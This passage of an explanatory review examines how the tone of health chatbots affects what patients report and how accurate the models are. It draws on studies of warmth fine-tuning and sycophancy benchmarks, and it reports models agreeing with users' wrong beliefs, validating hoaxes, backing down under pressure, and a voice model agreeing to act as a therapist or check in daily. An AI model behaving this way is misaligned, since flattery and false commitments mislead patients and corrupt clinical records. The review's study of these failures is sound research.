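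The chatbot was friendly and rather flattering. It told one artist and designer, "I am very impressed by what you do." But it also asked each person for more detail 2.9 times on average, and people complied 71% of the time. With about two extra replies per person, 13 words in each would be enough to explain the whole difference in length. The chatbot could also object to some nonsense answers and ask again. Among people who finished, 2.5% gave the chatbot only irrelevant answers, compared with 9% on the form.

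Xiao and colleagues say their data can't separate the effects of the chatbot's different skills. The comparison also covers only people who finished, 54% of those who started with the chatbot and 24% of those who started the form, so the two groups may not have been equally motivated. Several of the researchers worked for Juji, which made the chatbot. Still, the chatbot's users were no more enthusiastic about buying the games, so its friendliness doesn't seem to have made their opinions more positive.

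*AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* gives better evidence that follow-up questions work even when a chatbot has little personality. In July 2024, researchers at the survey organisation NORC randomly assigned 1,800 American adults to a survey with no follow-ups or to versions in which a chatbot could ask one after each open question. They chose not to make the chatbot seem human. The follow-ups led to more detailed and informative answers, although people found the experience slightly worse.

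The kind of follow-up matters too. Jacobsen, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys*, had 64 people talk to a GPT-4o chatbot about stress caused by technology. All versions acknowledged answers neutrally, but each used a different kind of follow-up question. If somebody had said that technology could be stressful, the chatbot might ask:

- what they were doing when they felt stressed (descriptive)
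- for a recent example (idiographic)
- what "stressful" meant to them (clarifying)
- why they thought technology was stressful (explanatory)

Asking for an example worked best overall, and asking why worked worst. Answers to the "why" questions were significantly less relevant, specific and clear than answers to requests for an example, even though people sent more messages in reply to them (404 against 228). People also rated the "why" questions 6.3 out of 7 for repetitiveness.

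Each version had only 16 people, so the exact ranking may not be reliable. In one of the paper's tables, the "why" questions also have some of the highest average scores, which contradicts the researchers' statistical comparisons and conclusions, so the rows may be mislabelled. The experiment had no version without follow-ups, so it shows which kind worked best but not how much any of them helped.

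For a patient who rarely flosses, the finding would favour "Can you tell me about the last time you skipped it?" over "Why don't you floss?" The second question could also sound like an accusation, which would matter more in a clinic than in a survey about technology. But a questionnaire sometimes needs an overall rating rather than an example. A patient who has just described her worst night of the week in detail may find it harder to rate her sleep fairly over all seven days, so the agent could ask for the rating first.

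Letting patients speak might lengthen their answers more than any change of tone. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, voice interviews produced much longer answers than text interviews, and people gave them at a faster pace. Typed answers often packed more into each sentence, so the difference in content was probably smaller than the difference in length. The voice and text versions also used different models and interfaces. Many respondents would prefer a standard survey next time, particularly after the text interview, which took a lot of effort. That is a serious drawback for a clinic that wants weekly answers.

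### An easier tool that collected less

People can find a chatbot easier to use than a form but report less information to it. Nguyen, Sedoc and Taylor (2024), in *Usability, Engagement, and Report Usefulness of Chatbot-Based Family Health History Data Collection*, randomly assigned people recruited online to record their relatives' illnesses with either a form or KIT, a scripted chatbot with a picture of a nurse. The main analysis covered 108 form users and 97 KIT users. KIT scored much higher for usability (80.2 against 61.9 out of 100), and its users finished about two minutes sooner. But KIT users reported fewer conditions on average (7.8 against 10.1), a result that the paper's abstract mistakenly reverses.

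The likely reason is how the two methods presented the conditions, not their tone. The form took everybody through all 11 groups of conditions, while KIT first asked people which groups applied to their family and then showed them only those. The researchers added this shortcut after a pilot study to spare people irrelevant questions. But someone who knows her father had gout may not know which group it belongs to, and if she doesn't pick the right one, she never sees gout on the list. Nguyen and colleagues didn't require people to enter their real family history, so nobody can check how many conditions each method missed.

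Of the 27 comments on KIT's personality, 17 were positive and 10 described it as robotic, including one that called it "very impersonal and formal". Another person liked that KIT was friendly but kept "the distance of being a chat bot", because this made mistakes less awkward. That could help with a family history, where many answers are uncertain and patients may have to admit that they don't know what a grandfather died of. But a warmer or more formal KIT would still have hidden the same questions, so before changing its tone, a clinic should make sure that patients see every question they need to answer.

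## Can a warm tone make the agent itself less accurate?

Even when a patient answers carefully and truthfully, her record can be wrong if the agent makes a mistake in explaining what counts as one drink, answering her questions, or summarising what she said. Making a language model warmer could therefore make records less accurate if it makes the model worse at these tasks.

The main evidence comes from Ibrahim and colleagues, who fine-tuned five models on 3,667 ChatGPT replies rewritten to sound warmer. They asked each model the same questions before and after this training.

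### What the warm models got wrong

The researchers used four sets of questions with answers they could check. The medical questions came from exams, so the researchers reworded them to sound like a relative asking for help, changing "A 15-year-old boy" to "My brother, a 15-year-old". The models answered in their own words, GPT-4o marked the answers, and people checked a sample of the marks.

| Question set | What it covers | Questions | Rise in error rate (percentage points) |
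|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 500 | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 500 | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories and false news | 125 | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 500 | 4.9 |

The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the question set. Training them to be warmer raised the error rate by an average of 7.43 percentage points, after adjustment for differences between models and question sets. In a summary of the work, Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of the claim that coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models identify it as a hoax, but a warm one might respond that "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief!"

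The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest, Llama-8b, lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. A developer who ran only these tests would probably have missed the problem.

### Sad users and mistaken users

Patients rarely phrase their questions like an exam, so Ibrahim and colleagues also added a personal sentence to each test question. When the user expressed sadness, the accuracy gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. It shrank to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference.

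In another version, the user suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." This tests for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. Both kinds of model made more mistakes, but the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals', or 12.1 points higher if the user also expressed an emotion. About seven of the 11 points were already there when the user stated no belief, so the extra sycophancy accounts for only about four.

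Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that the models learned this link from people, who often soften the truth or avoid contradicting somebody to protect a relationship. If warm wording and agreement tend to occur together in human writing, training a model to write warmly could also make it agree more. A simpler explanation may be that the warm style in the training examples included "validating language" as well as empathy and informality, so the models may have learned to validate people fairly directly from those examples. An agent that was kind without endorsing what users said might make fewer of these errors, but the study didn't include one.

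Emotional messages can also reduce the accuracy of models that haven't been made warmer. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to questions from ten tests. The original Llama model's accuracy on medical reasoning fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes pointed users to crisis services instead of answering the question. A warm-trained version's accuracy fell only from 53% to 49%. In this test, unlike the Oxford one, warm training didn't make the model more sensitive to emotion.

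### Seven points or thirty?

The abstract of the Oxford paper states that warm models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher, but the average increase was 7.43 points. The paper doesn't show how the range was calculated. Most likely, it covers the worse combinations of model, question set and user message. It can't describe the average on any of the four question sets, since the largest was 8.6 points. It also can't describe every model, since one chart plots GPT-4o's losses on a scale that goes down to about 6 points, while the scale for Qwen-32b goes down to 25. For a typical question, 7.43 is the better figure to quote.

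Some publicity then reported the percentage-point figures as percentages. In *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want*, the press release for their paper, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote that warm training made chatbots "up to 30% less accurate" and that they made "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes". The news page of the researchers' Synthetic Society Lab lists a *Telegraph* story with the same 30 per cent figure. The University of Oxford's piece of the same title (2026) correctly uses percentage points.

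These statements mean quite different things. Suppose the original model gets 20 answers in 100 wrong:

| Statement | Wrong answers from the warm model |
|---|---|
| Average rise of 7.43 percentage points | about 27 |
| Rise of 10 to 30 percentage points | 30 to 50 |
| "10 to 30 per cent more mistakes" | 22 to 26 |
| "Up to 30% less accurate" | up to 44 |

Errors rose by an average of 60.3% relative to the original models, so "10 to 30 per cent more mistakes" is too low. The average is high partly because the original models made few errors on some sets, especially Disinfo, where even a small rise is a large percentage increase.

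### Was the warmth to blame?

Further training can damage a model, whatever the tone. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The cold models consistently made fewer errors than the warm ones, and the difference was significant in 79% of the comparisons.

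The warm models' shorter answers explain little of the gap, since adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.43 to 6.99 points. The warm and cold versions of GPT-4o are less comparable, because cold training was unstable and required a gentler setting. The researchers also acknowledge that the two styles may differ in more than warmth. An instruction to be direct could by itself make a model more willing to correct people.

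Shi and colleagues used a different control, the three small models they had trained on ChatGPT's original replies with no change of tone. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | MedQA: before | MedQA: original replies | MedQA: warm rewrites | TriviaQA: before | TriviaQA: original replies | TriviaQA: warm rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59 | 57 | 56 | 66 | 64 | 60 |
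| Qwen3-8B | 66 | 63 | 62 | 54 | 49 | 45 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68 | 58 | 59 | 49 | 35 | 44 |

On medical questions, training on the original replies lowered accuracy almost as much as training on the warm rewrites. On general knowledge questions, the warm rewrites lowered accuracy more than the originals did for two models and less for the third. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause was a mismatch between the training conversations and the test questions.

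The two teams' results may both be right for the models they used. Shi and colleagues trained only small models, on nearly ten times as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues, which gave the models more opportunity to lose existing knowledge. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control on larger models. Shi and colleagues also used multiple-choice medical questions, which leave a model less room to hedge or agree with a user than a free conversation does.

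Some of Shi and colleagues' own results also count against warmth. They trained the same three models on two versions of their smaller, task-matched set of examples, one warm throughout and one with a tone chosen for each task. One test measured whether a model would contradict its earlier answers under pressure. Training on the warm version lowered the models' honesty scores on this test by 23, 9 and 13 points. Training on the other version lowered two of the scores by 8 and 6 points and raised the third by 20. Warmth may therefore harm a model's ability to stand by its answers more than it harms its knowledge.

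### Asking for warmth in a prompt

Many health agents get their tone from a system prompt rather than fine-tuning. Ibrahim and colleagues tested system prompts on Llama-70b, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o, using the warmth instructions from their fine-tuning work. Accuracy tended to fall, but less than after fine-tuning and less consistently across models and tasks. The largest drops were 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama, both when the user had stated a wrong belief.

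Shi and colleagues gave a similar prompt to smaller models and found larger changes in accuracy, in both directions. GPT-4o-mini's general-knowledge score fell from 73% to 62%. Llama's medical reasoning score fell from 43% to 22%, but its mathematics score rose from 39% to 65%. The researchers think the long, detailed prompt may have helped Llama reason through the mathematics problems. If so, comparing a warm prompt with a short plain one tests the amount of guidance as well as the tone. GPT-4o-mini got its best general-knowledge score when they asked it to be warm about feelings but direct about facts.

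### Newer models and better training

All five models in the Oxford experiment date from 2024, and the fine-tuning was simple. Ibrahim and colleagues concede that companies may use more sophisticated training, and that messages combining personal disclosures, emotions and factual questions may be rare in practice. They also argue that their test was cautious in some ways, because they trained the models on ordinary conversations rather than intimate ones.

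Sycophancy persists in newer models. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested eight of them in 500 conversations each, on topics including health, work and family. In each conversation, a simulated user put pressure on the model over five messages. Another model then judged the transcripts for sycophancy, including undue praise and one-sided advice. It separately judged whether the replies acknowledged the user's feelings accurately and respected the user's choices. With an ordinary prompt, the models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the conversations designed to test for sycophancy.

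Pulipaka and colleagues then tried a prompt that put accuracy first, and a third one that asked for firmness about facts together with proportionate warmth. These are the failure rates for two of the models:

| Model and prompt | Sycophancy | Failure to respond well to feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, firm and warm | 24.9% | 0.9% |
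| GPT-6 Astra, ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, firm and warm | 8.2% | at most 0.9% |

The firm and warm prompt avoided most of the trade-off, but Pulipaka and colleagues wrote it to do well on their own scoring rules, so it might do less well elsewhere. They also did not repeat the Oxford experiment, since they never made a model warmer while keeping everything else the same. Their results show that newer models still give in to users, and that a developer can reduce this without making the agent cold.

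Of the sycophancy failures the judge cited, 94% came after the model's first reply, so a clinic that tests its agent with single questions could easily miss them.

Training can also limit the accuracy lost to warmth. When Shi and colleagues used their smaller, task-matched set with warm replies throughout, MedQA scores changed by no more than two points in any of the three models. On a separate test of medical reasoning, Llama gained four points, while Qwen lost six and DeepSeek one. These versions scored higher than the originals on most empathy measures, although on counselling questions two models gained only slightly and Qwen's score fell. When the training replies to medical questions were professional instead of warm, MedQA scores were slightly lower, but two of the three models did slightly better on the reasoning test. The warm versions' loss of honesty under pressure is more worrying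 for a health agent, because patients do push back.

### A rational and an empathic triage agent

These tests all measure the model's answers, but a warm agent could also affect how people use those answers. In *How large language model-powered conversational agents influence decision making in domestic medical triage*, Gomez, Yin and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 49 adults to consult a rational or an empathic agent, both running on GPT-4. Triage means deciding how urgently somebody needs care. Each participant read five descriptions of another person's symptoms, such as constipation in a friend's baby, and rated the urgency from 0 to 100 before and after talking to the agent. The rational agent explained why it was asking each question, and the empathic one offered sympathy.

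The researchers measured how far people moved towards the agent's advice:

weight of advice = |final rating − first rating| / |advice − first rating|

If somebody first chose 20, heard that the case was "urgent" (which counts as 62.5) and moved to 50, they would have moved 30 of the 42.5 points towards "urgent", a weight of about 0.71. The average weight was 0.62 for the rational agent and 0.63 for the empathic one. Participants' accuracy rose from 32% to 47% with the rational agent and from 37% to 48% with the empathic one. Neither these gains nor participants' trust differed significantly between the two agents.

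This experiment doesn't tell us much about warmth, because participants hardly noticed the difference. They rated the empathic agent 4.21 out of 5 for being responsive and warm and the rational one 3.99, a gap that could be due to chance, although software that scores empathy in text found a large difference. The rational agent's own advice was right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for the empathic agent. Judging by the averages and standard deviations, the margin of error on that difference is about 11 points either way, so the results are consistent with both no effect and a loss of accuracy as large as the one found at Oxford.

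Gomez and colleagues found that people who were less sure of their first rating moved it further towards the advice. A patient who can't remember exactly how much she drank might accept an agent's guess for the same reason.

### When the agent speaks

A voice agent can convey warmth through its voice as well as its words. *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations* (Kim, Jagdagdorj and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) tested the speech model gpt-realtime with 38 scripts about problems such as depression, bereavement and thoughts of self-harm. In each script, a synthetic voice gradually disclosed more over six turns. In the seventh, it asked the model either to be a continuing presence ("check in on me every day") or to take on a role ("be my therapist").

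When the user asked for a commitment, the model agreed in 58% of the conversations where it answered in speech and 63% of those where it answered in text, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Its wording grew warmer throughout the conversation, but it rarely made a commitment before the user asked for one. The researchers conclude that the request mattered more than the growing warmth. They did not compare a warm version of the model with a plain one, so the "warmth-mediated" harm in their title remains a hypothesis.

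The voice didn't match the words. Compared with the first three replies, the last was on average about four and a half seconds shorter, as well as faster, lower and quieter, and the researchers' acoustic measure of warmth fell. The change in the voice would not have been visible in transcripts alone. However, a quiet, low voice might sound gentle to somebody who is grieving, and the two people who listened to a sample of 30 clips didn't agree well on how warm the clips sounded.

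Kim and colleagues also gave the model 500 medical questions in text and in speech. Accuracy was 3.4 points lower in speech, or 5.1 points lower when the user began by expressing fear. Expressing fear had no detectable effect by itself, so the loss seems to come from speech rather than anyone's tone.

If a patient asks a weekly symptom agent to check on her every day, agreeing would be an error because she may then count on calls that the clinic has not scheduled.

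### From wrong answers to wrong records

None of these experiments had an agent interview real patients and then compared its records with the truth, so any effect of sycophancy on patient data is an inference. That inference needs some care because interviewing differs from answering exam questions. A model's training data may include the capital of France, but it won't include how many drinks a patient had. If she had fourteen but types only "six", a firm agent will record the same wrong number as an agreeable one.

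The agent can improve on a patient's answer only when it has something to check it against. Suppose the woman with fourteen drinks says she had six, because wine with dinner doesn't count. An agreeable agent might reply "That makes sense!" and record six. A firmer one would tell her to include drinks with meals and ask again. Or she might say she took all her tablets, after mentioning earlier that she ran out on Thursday. An agent trained to sound supportive might not ask about the contradiction, since the question could seem like an accusation. The back-pain agent that accepted a height of 59 centimetres shows that agents can miss even obvious errors, though its tone probably wasn't the cause.

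An agent can also supply the answer itself. When a patient is struggling to remember, it might kindly try to help by asking, "It sounds like about ten, is that right?" If she agrees, the record will contain the agent's estimate as her answer.

If the Oxford result carries over to interviews, these failures would be most common when patients are sad, which is also when clinics often most need accurate answers. But an agent that objects too quickly could also do harm. A pain score that jumps from 3 to 8 in a day may be true, and a patient who has to defend it might report a lower score next time to avoid the argument. An agent can correct a misunderstanding about what counts as a drink, but it has no grounds for overruling a patient about her own pain.

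## Do different patients need different tones?

Suppose half of a clinic's patients answer more carefully when an agent is gentle and the other half when it is blunt. An experiment comparing the two tones would show no average difference, so the clinic might conclude that tone doesn't matter, even though every patient would benefit from getting the right one. Researchers have looked for such differences between patients by asking them which tone they would like and by measuring how they react to the one they get, but the two methods don't always produce the same results.

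### What patients say they want

Moradbakhti, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Enhanced Conversational Agents for Personalized Asthma Support in People With Asthma*, surveyed 1,257 UK adults with asthma through the polling company YouGov. Of these, 53%, or about 666 people, were interested in using an asthma chatbot. They could tick as many descriptions of its manner as they liked:

| Description | People who chose it | Share of about 666 |
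|---|---|---|
| Reassuring | 343 | 52% |
| Like talking to a nurse | 335 | 50% |
| Friendly | 316 | 47% |
| Caring | 261 | 39% |
| Good listener | 198 | 30% |
| Like talking to a doctor | 196 | 29% |
| Direct | 164 | 25% |
| Informal | 147 | 22% |

Moradbakhti and colleagues conclude that most respondents preferred a reassuring, friendly, nurse-like chatbot, but even the most popular description appealed to only about half of those interested. The descriptions also overlap, since a nurse can be direct, and someone who ticked both "direct" and "reassuring" may want one agent with both qualities. The counts therefore can't show whether patients fall into separate groups that need different agents.

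These people had not used the chatbot, and they already liked the idea of one. Those who were neutral or uninterested might want something else, and a clinic would find them the hardest to engage. Some of them worried that a chatbot would give only generic advice. They wanted advice that fitted their own asthma, which a different tone wouldn't provide.

MacNeill, Luke and Doucet (2025), in *Individual differences in views toward healthcare conversational agents*, surveyed 227 Americans and Canadians. On average, respondents preferred an agent that communicates in text, lets them type freely, has no body and presents itself like a health professional. People with better digital health literacy preferred text more strongly, and less conscientious people more strongly preferred an agent without a body. These differences mostly concern the agent's format, so knowing that a patient is conscientious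 wouldn't help a developer choose between a casual and a formal greeting.

Gross, Schachner and colleagues (2021), in *Personalization of Conversational Agent-Patient Interaction Styles for Chronic Disease Management*, asked about something closer to tone. They posted a questionnaire to patients of a Swiss hospital, and 117 people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease, chose between four sample conversations. Each showed a way in which doctors deal with patients:

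- Paternalistic: the agent decides what is best (7 people chose this).
- Informative: it gives the facts and leaves the decision to the patient (34).
- Interpretive: it helps patients work out what they want, then lets them decide (26).
- Deliberative: it discusses the options and reaches a decision together with the patient (50).

The styles differ in who makes the decision as well as in tone. Still, the patients clearly didn't want an agent that told them what to do.

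### What happened when patients couldn't choose

Gross and colleagues then randomly assigned 123 other COPD patients, with an average age of 68, to a paternalistic or a deliberative version of a scripted chatbot called Robo. Afterwards, they asked the patients whether Robo had motivated them to do the exercise it proposed. About 83% of those with the paternalistic version said yes, compared with 65% with the deliberative version. Only 6% of patients had chosen the paternalistic style in the questionnaire, but it seemed to motivate people better.

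Modest evidence suggests that a patient may enjoy being consulted but be more likely to exercise when told to. When the researchers adjusted for age, sex and education, the difference between the versions stayed about the same size but was no longer statistically significant. Patients who call a chatbot motivating also may not exercise. Patients were about equally inclined to continue with either version.

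The researchers also report that older patients got on better with the paternalistic Robo and younger patients with the deliberative one. They suggest that a patient's age and experience with the disease could be enough to choose a style, but the evidence is too weak to justify that rule. The age difference appeared only when the analysis also included disease severity, knowledge and experience. That analysis used 13 predictors and only 67 patients, because the others had not given all that information. In the simpler analysis of 113 patients, age made no significant difference to which version worked better.

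The questionnaire results don't support the rule either. Of the 77 patients over 60, only one chose the paternalistic style, compared with four of the 12 aged 40 to 50.

An experiment in Germany found a different pattern. In July 2017, Nißen, Rüegger and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Health Care Chatbot Personas With Different Social Roles*, had 251 adults try a scripted chatbot that offered coaching on personality change. They randomly assigned 202 of them to one of four versions:

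- The PersonalityCoach represented a university institute and wrote impersonally.
- Dr. Change, a psychotherapist, used the formal "Sie" and professional language.
- Milo or Mila, a former participant in the programme, used the informal "du", emojis and jokes.
- MySelfCoach imitated the user's own inner voice.

On average, the four versions scored about the same on closeness, emotional bond and intention to use. But people aged 40 or over rated their bond with the inner voice 1.19 points higher than younger people did, while younger people rated their willingness to keep using Dr. Change 0.81 points higher than older people did. The age groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of Milo and Mila, the versions most like an ordinary friendly chatbot.

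The older Germans seemed to respond better to a chatbot without much authority, while the older Swiss patients may have responded better to one that took charge. The studies don't strictly contradict each other, because "older" started at 40 in one and the average patient was 68 in the other, and an inner voice isn't the opposite of a paternalistic doctor. But a developer designing a chatbot for a 70-year-old might choose a stern doctor after reading one study and something much closer to a friend after reading the other.

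### A chatbot designed for Black women

Designers can also match an agent to its patients by ethnicity and shared experience. *A randomized factorial experiment to optimize the design* (Langevin, Kalidindi and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot developed with Cierra Sisters, a support organisation for the Black community, to encourage Black women in the US to schedule breast cancer screening. Four versions had a picture of a Black woman called Ebony, who was either a doctor or a breast cancer survivor and wrote either politely or directly. The polite versions used "we" and questions such as "would you like…?", while the direct versions used commands and words such as "now". A fifth version gave the facts without a name, picture or personal style.

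Between August and December 2022, 494 Black women aged 40 to 74 each watched an animated clip of one version and rated it. These are the average scores out of 5:

| Version | Trust | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|
| Polite doctor | 3.73 | 3.84 |
| Direct doctor | 3.68 | 3.60 |
| Polite survivor | 3.68 | 3.58 |
| Direct survivor | 3.68 | 3.36 |
| No persona | 3.54 | 3.50 |

The polite doctor scored highest on trust and intention, and significantly higher on both than the version without a persona (p = 0.04 for each). But across all five versions, neither trust (p = 0.29) nor intention (p = 0.07) differed significantly. With several versions to compare, one could easily score higher than the version without a persona by chance.

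It is also unclear whether politeness made the difference, because the women rated the polite and direct versions about the same for both politeness and directness. In their comments, though, 25 of 191 women who saw a polite version called it warm, caring or friendly, compared with 13 of 176 who saw a direct one. They may have noticed friendliness more than politeness.

Langevin and colleagues had reasonably expected the direct style to do better. In earlier interviews by other researchers, older Black adults with chronic conditions had favoured directness in health chatbots because it seemed more factual and less biased. That preference didn't carry over to a different group of Black patients doing a different task.

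Even if the polite doctor's advantage is real, it does little to predict which version will suit an individual patient. Women who saw the polite doctor scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on intention to use the chatbot than women who saw the plain version. If you picked one woman at random from each group, the one who saw the polite doctor would be more willing to use the chatbot only about 58% of the time, counting ties as half. A clinic that gave every Black woman the polite version would therefore be choosing the less suitable one for many of them.

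The comments about Ebony show that people in the same group can react differently. Many women appreciated seeing a Black woman, and one who saw the plain version suggested adding an African American avatar. Others felt stereotyped or targeted. Sixteen of the 367 women who commented on a version with Ebony objected to her name, including one who wrote, "Why Dr. Ebony? Very stereotypical." Eleven of the 16 were in the doctor groups.

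A participant in an earlier focus group had suggested the name, and the founder of Cierra Sisters had chosen the picture. Consulting community members is still sensible, but it can't ensure that other members will feel the same way.

Several women also disliked hearing a chatbot claim that a mammogram had saved its life, since software can't have had cancer. Seitz found a similar problem with chatbots that claimed to share a patient's feelings. An agent can truthfully say that many women feel nervous about screening without inventing a medical history to seem more like the patient.

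### Different reactions to the same receptionist

Asa is a generative AI receptionist that contacts patients over WhatsApp and books cervical screening appointments for the UK's National Health Service. In *Patient perceptions of rapport in a health appointment booking chatbot*, Dippold, Ghosh and Mold (2026) interviewed seven patients at the London surgery that tried Asa and surveyed 300 people eligible for screening. According to the University of Surrey's *Pushy NHS chatbots risk putting patients off screening appointments, researchers warn* (2026), people who responded well to Asa called it "friendly", "kind" and "not forceful".

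Several patients said Asa made it easier to disclose sensitive information. For example, they said it would be easier to tell a female-presenting AI than a male receptionist that they had to cancel because of their period. That could be because Asa seemed female, because it was software, or because they didn't have to speak aloud. The study didn't compare different versions of Asa, so we don't know how much its tone helped.

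Other patients trusted Asa less because of its humanlike manner. Many were suspicious when it invited them to "chat to me as if I am a real person", and some found "Let's book you in" aggressive. Developers can't make an agent polite just by choosing words from a list. The breast screening experiment used words such as "we" and "us" to make its chatbot more polite, but the "us" in "let's" didn't stop Asa's sentence from sounding like an order.

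Some of these complaints could be resolved without giving each patient a different agent. Many people found follow-up messages within 24 hours intrusive, and the pressure to reply quickly felt particularly unfair to patients with mental health problems, neurodivergent conditions or demanding caring responsibilities. The surgery could wait longer before reminding anyone, without first finding out who was depressed, and patients who didn't mind the quick reminders would lose little.

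Dippold points out that chatbots can fail when their language models aren't tuned to differences in how people interact. For instance, a patient might write "I can't do Tuesday" instead of asking for a new appointment. The agent needs to recognise this as a request, but it doesn't have to copy the patient's style.

### Health literacy, age and mental health

*The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* (Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem, 2026) tested whether people's response to an agent's manner depends on their health literacy, the ability to find, understand and use health information. Fifty-seven people recruited online read a short conversation about coffee and heart health with either a friendly or a scientific agent. One of the agent's three answers contained an error, which readers could find by following links to the sources. The effect of the agent's manner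 on how people checked the sources and how risky they found the agent depended on their health literacy.

The study had too few people to guide the choice of tone, but this result is a reason for more research. The two agents also differed in how hard they were to read. The friendly one said that filtered coffee was less likely to "mess up your cholesterol levels", while the scientific one called it "less atherogenic", meaning less likely to clog the arteries. A patient with low health literacy may need the easier words without wanting the slang. A clinic can use plain language for everyone and decide separately how friendly the agent should be.

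The conversational format may itself help these patients. Degachi and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Bickmore and colleagues in which people with low health literacy used a conversational search tool to find clinical trials they could not find with an ordinary search.

The two experiments with teenagers described earlier tested a casual chatbot and a humanised one. Neither included adults, so they can't show that teenagers need a different tone. A casual chatbot that works well with teenagers might work equally well with their parents. To show that teenagers need a different tone, a study would have to test the same tones on both groups and find that the effect of tone differed by age.

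The COPD, German and breast screening experiments give no direct guidance on tone for people with depression or social anxiety, because none of them compared its effects by mental health. People who are very afraid of judgement are probably more sensitive to signs of approval and disapproval, but a sympathetic agent might either relieve them or make them feel more closely watched. An experiment with healthy adults can't show which reaction a clinic should expect.

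### Should the clinic choose a tone for each patient?

The main argument for matching an agent's tone to the patient is that patients want different things, and good nurses adjust to each one. People may also like agents whose personalities resemble their own, though Rahman and Desai's travel-planning experiment gave only weak evidence of this.

Hwang, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Applying the Persona of User's Family Member and the Doctor*, took matching much further by building chatbots that imitated each participant's own doctor or a particular relative. The participants were 11 South Korean adults with metabolic syndrome, a combination of risk factors for heart disease and diabetes. They felt closest to the imitation relative, trusted the imitation doctor most, and found both more acceptable than a neutral chatbot. One said the chatbot based on her daughter was "less annoying than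 any others" because she loved her daughter.

This shows that a familiar manner can have a strong effect, at least on a few people in a short test. Hwang and colleagues measured intimacy, trust and acceptance but did not check whether people answered truthfully, so their study doesn't show that the manner leads to better answers. Their chatbots dealt with drinking and smoking, among other things, and a woman who hides her drinking from her family might be especially reluctant to report fourteen drinks to a chatbot that sounds like her daughter.

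Matching also requires the clinic to guess which tone will suit each patient. If it guesses from age or ethnicity, it will be wrong for many patients, and some will feel stereotyped when they realise why their agent talks as it does. More detailed information might improve the guesses, but the clinic would have to collect more about each patient. Gross and colleagues see it as an advantage that their rule needs only age and disease experience, which it would be if the rule worked.

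Matching tone to patients can also make their answers impossible to compare. Suppose a clinic gives everybody under 40 a casual agent and everybody else a formal one, then finds that the younger patients report more drinking. They may drink more, or the casual agent may have encouraged them to report more. Because age determined which agent each patient had, the clinic's records can't separate these explanations, however many patients it has.

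### Letting patients choose

Moradbakhti and colleagues suggest that developers could instead let patients choose from several personalities, which would also give them a sense of control. Developers would then not have to guess a patient's preference from age or ethnicity. A woman who would rather discuss cervical screening with a female-presenting agent could pick one, without anyone assuming that all women want that. People's choices can also be hard to predict. In the German experiment, 16 of the 19 women who chose a version with a male or female avatar picked a female one, but so did 12 of the 22 men.

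Nißen and colleagues let 49 of their participants choose a chatbot. Twenty-nine chose Milo or Mila, the peer, eight chose the institution, eight chose Dr. Change and four chose the inner voice. People who chose the peer felt a stronger bond with it than people who were randomly assigned it (5.28 against 4.54), and they were more willing to keep using it.

The researchers take this as evidence for the benefits of choice, but the two groups aren't equivalent. Everyone who chose the peer presumably liked the idea of it, while the people who got it at random included some who would rather have had Dr. Change. That could explain the whole difference. Suppose that choosing has no effect in itself. About 59% of the people assigned to the peer would have chosen it anyway, and they would rate their bond at 5.28. The group would average 4.54 if the other 41% rated theirs at about 3.5:

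0.59 × 5.28 + 0.41 × 3.47 ≈ 4.54

People who wanted a professional would plausibly feel much less attached to a joking peer. To test the effect of choice itself, researchers could ask everyone which version they prefer, then give people that version, presenting it to some as their choice and to others as a random assignment.

This distinction matters to a clinic that wants to choose an agent for each patient. A good guess at the patient's preference could provide the benefit if it comes from getting the preferred agent, but even a perfect guess could not if it comes from having a say. A clinic that offers a menu may not care, since its patients would end up with an agent they like either way.

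Offering several agents also has drawbacks. Nißen and colleagues note that developing multiple chatbots takes more time and money, and each one needs testing. Patients may also choose a tone they enjoy even if they answer less accurately with it. None of the studies of choice or matching checked whether patients' answers were accurate.

Letting patients choose an agent's personality doesn't by itself make their answers comparable, especially if patients in more distress tend to pick the gentlest agent. Software that adjusts its personality during the conversation would make answers even harder to compare.

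A clinic could let patients choose the tone of the agent's greetings, explanations and reminders but keep the exact wording, order and answer options of the questionnaire. For example, a patient who chose a reassuring agent might read "Thank you, take your time with the next one", and a patient who chose a direct agent might read "Next question". Both would then see "How many alcoholic drinks did you have in the past seven days?" and the same definition of a drink.

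This would prevent the agent from accidentally asking patients different questions, as the back-pain agent could when it reworded items freely, but it doesn't guarantee comparable answers. Cox's chatbots asked about flossing in the same words, and people still gave somewhat more useful answers after a formal introduction than after a casual one. Similarly, a patient might count her drinks more carefully after "Take your time" than after "Next question."

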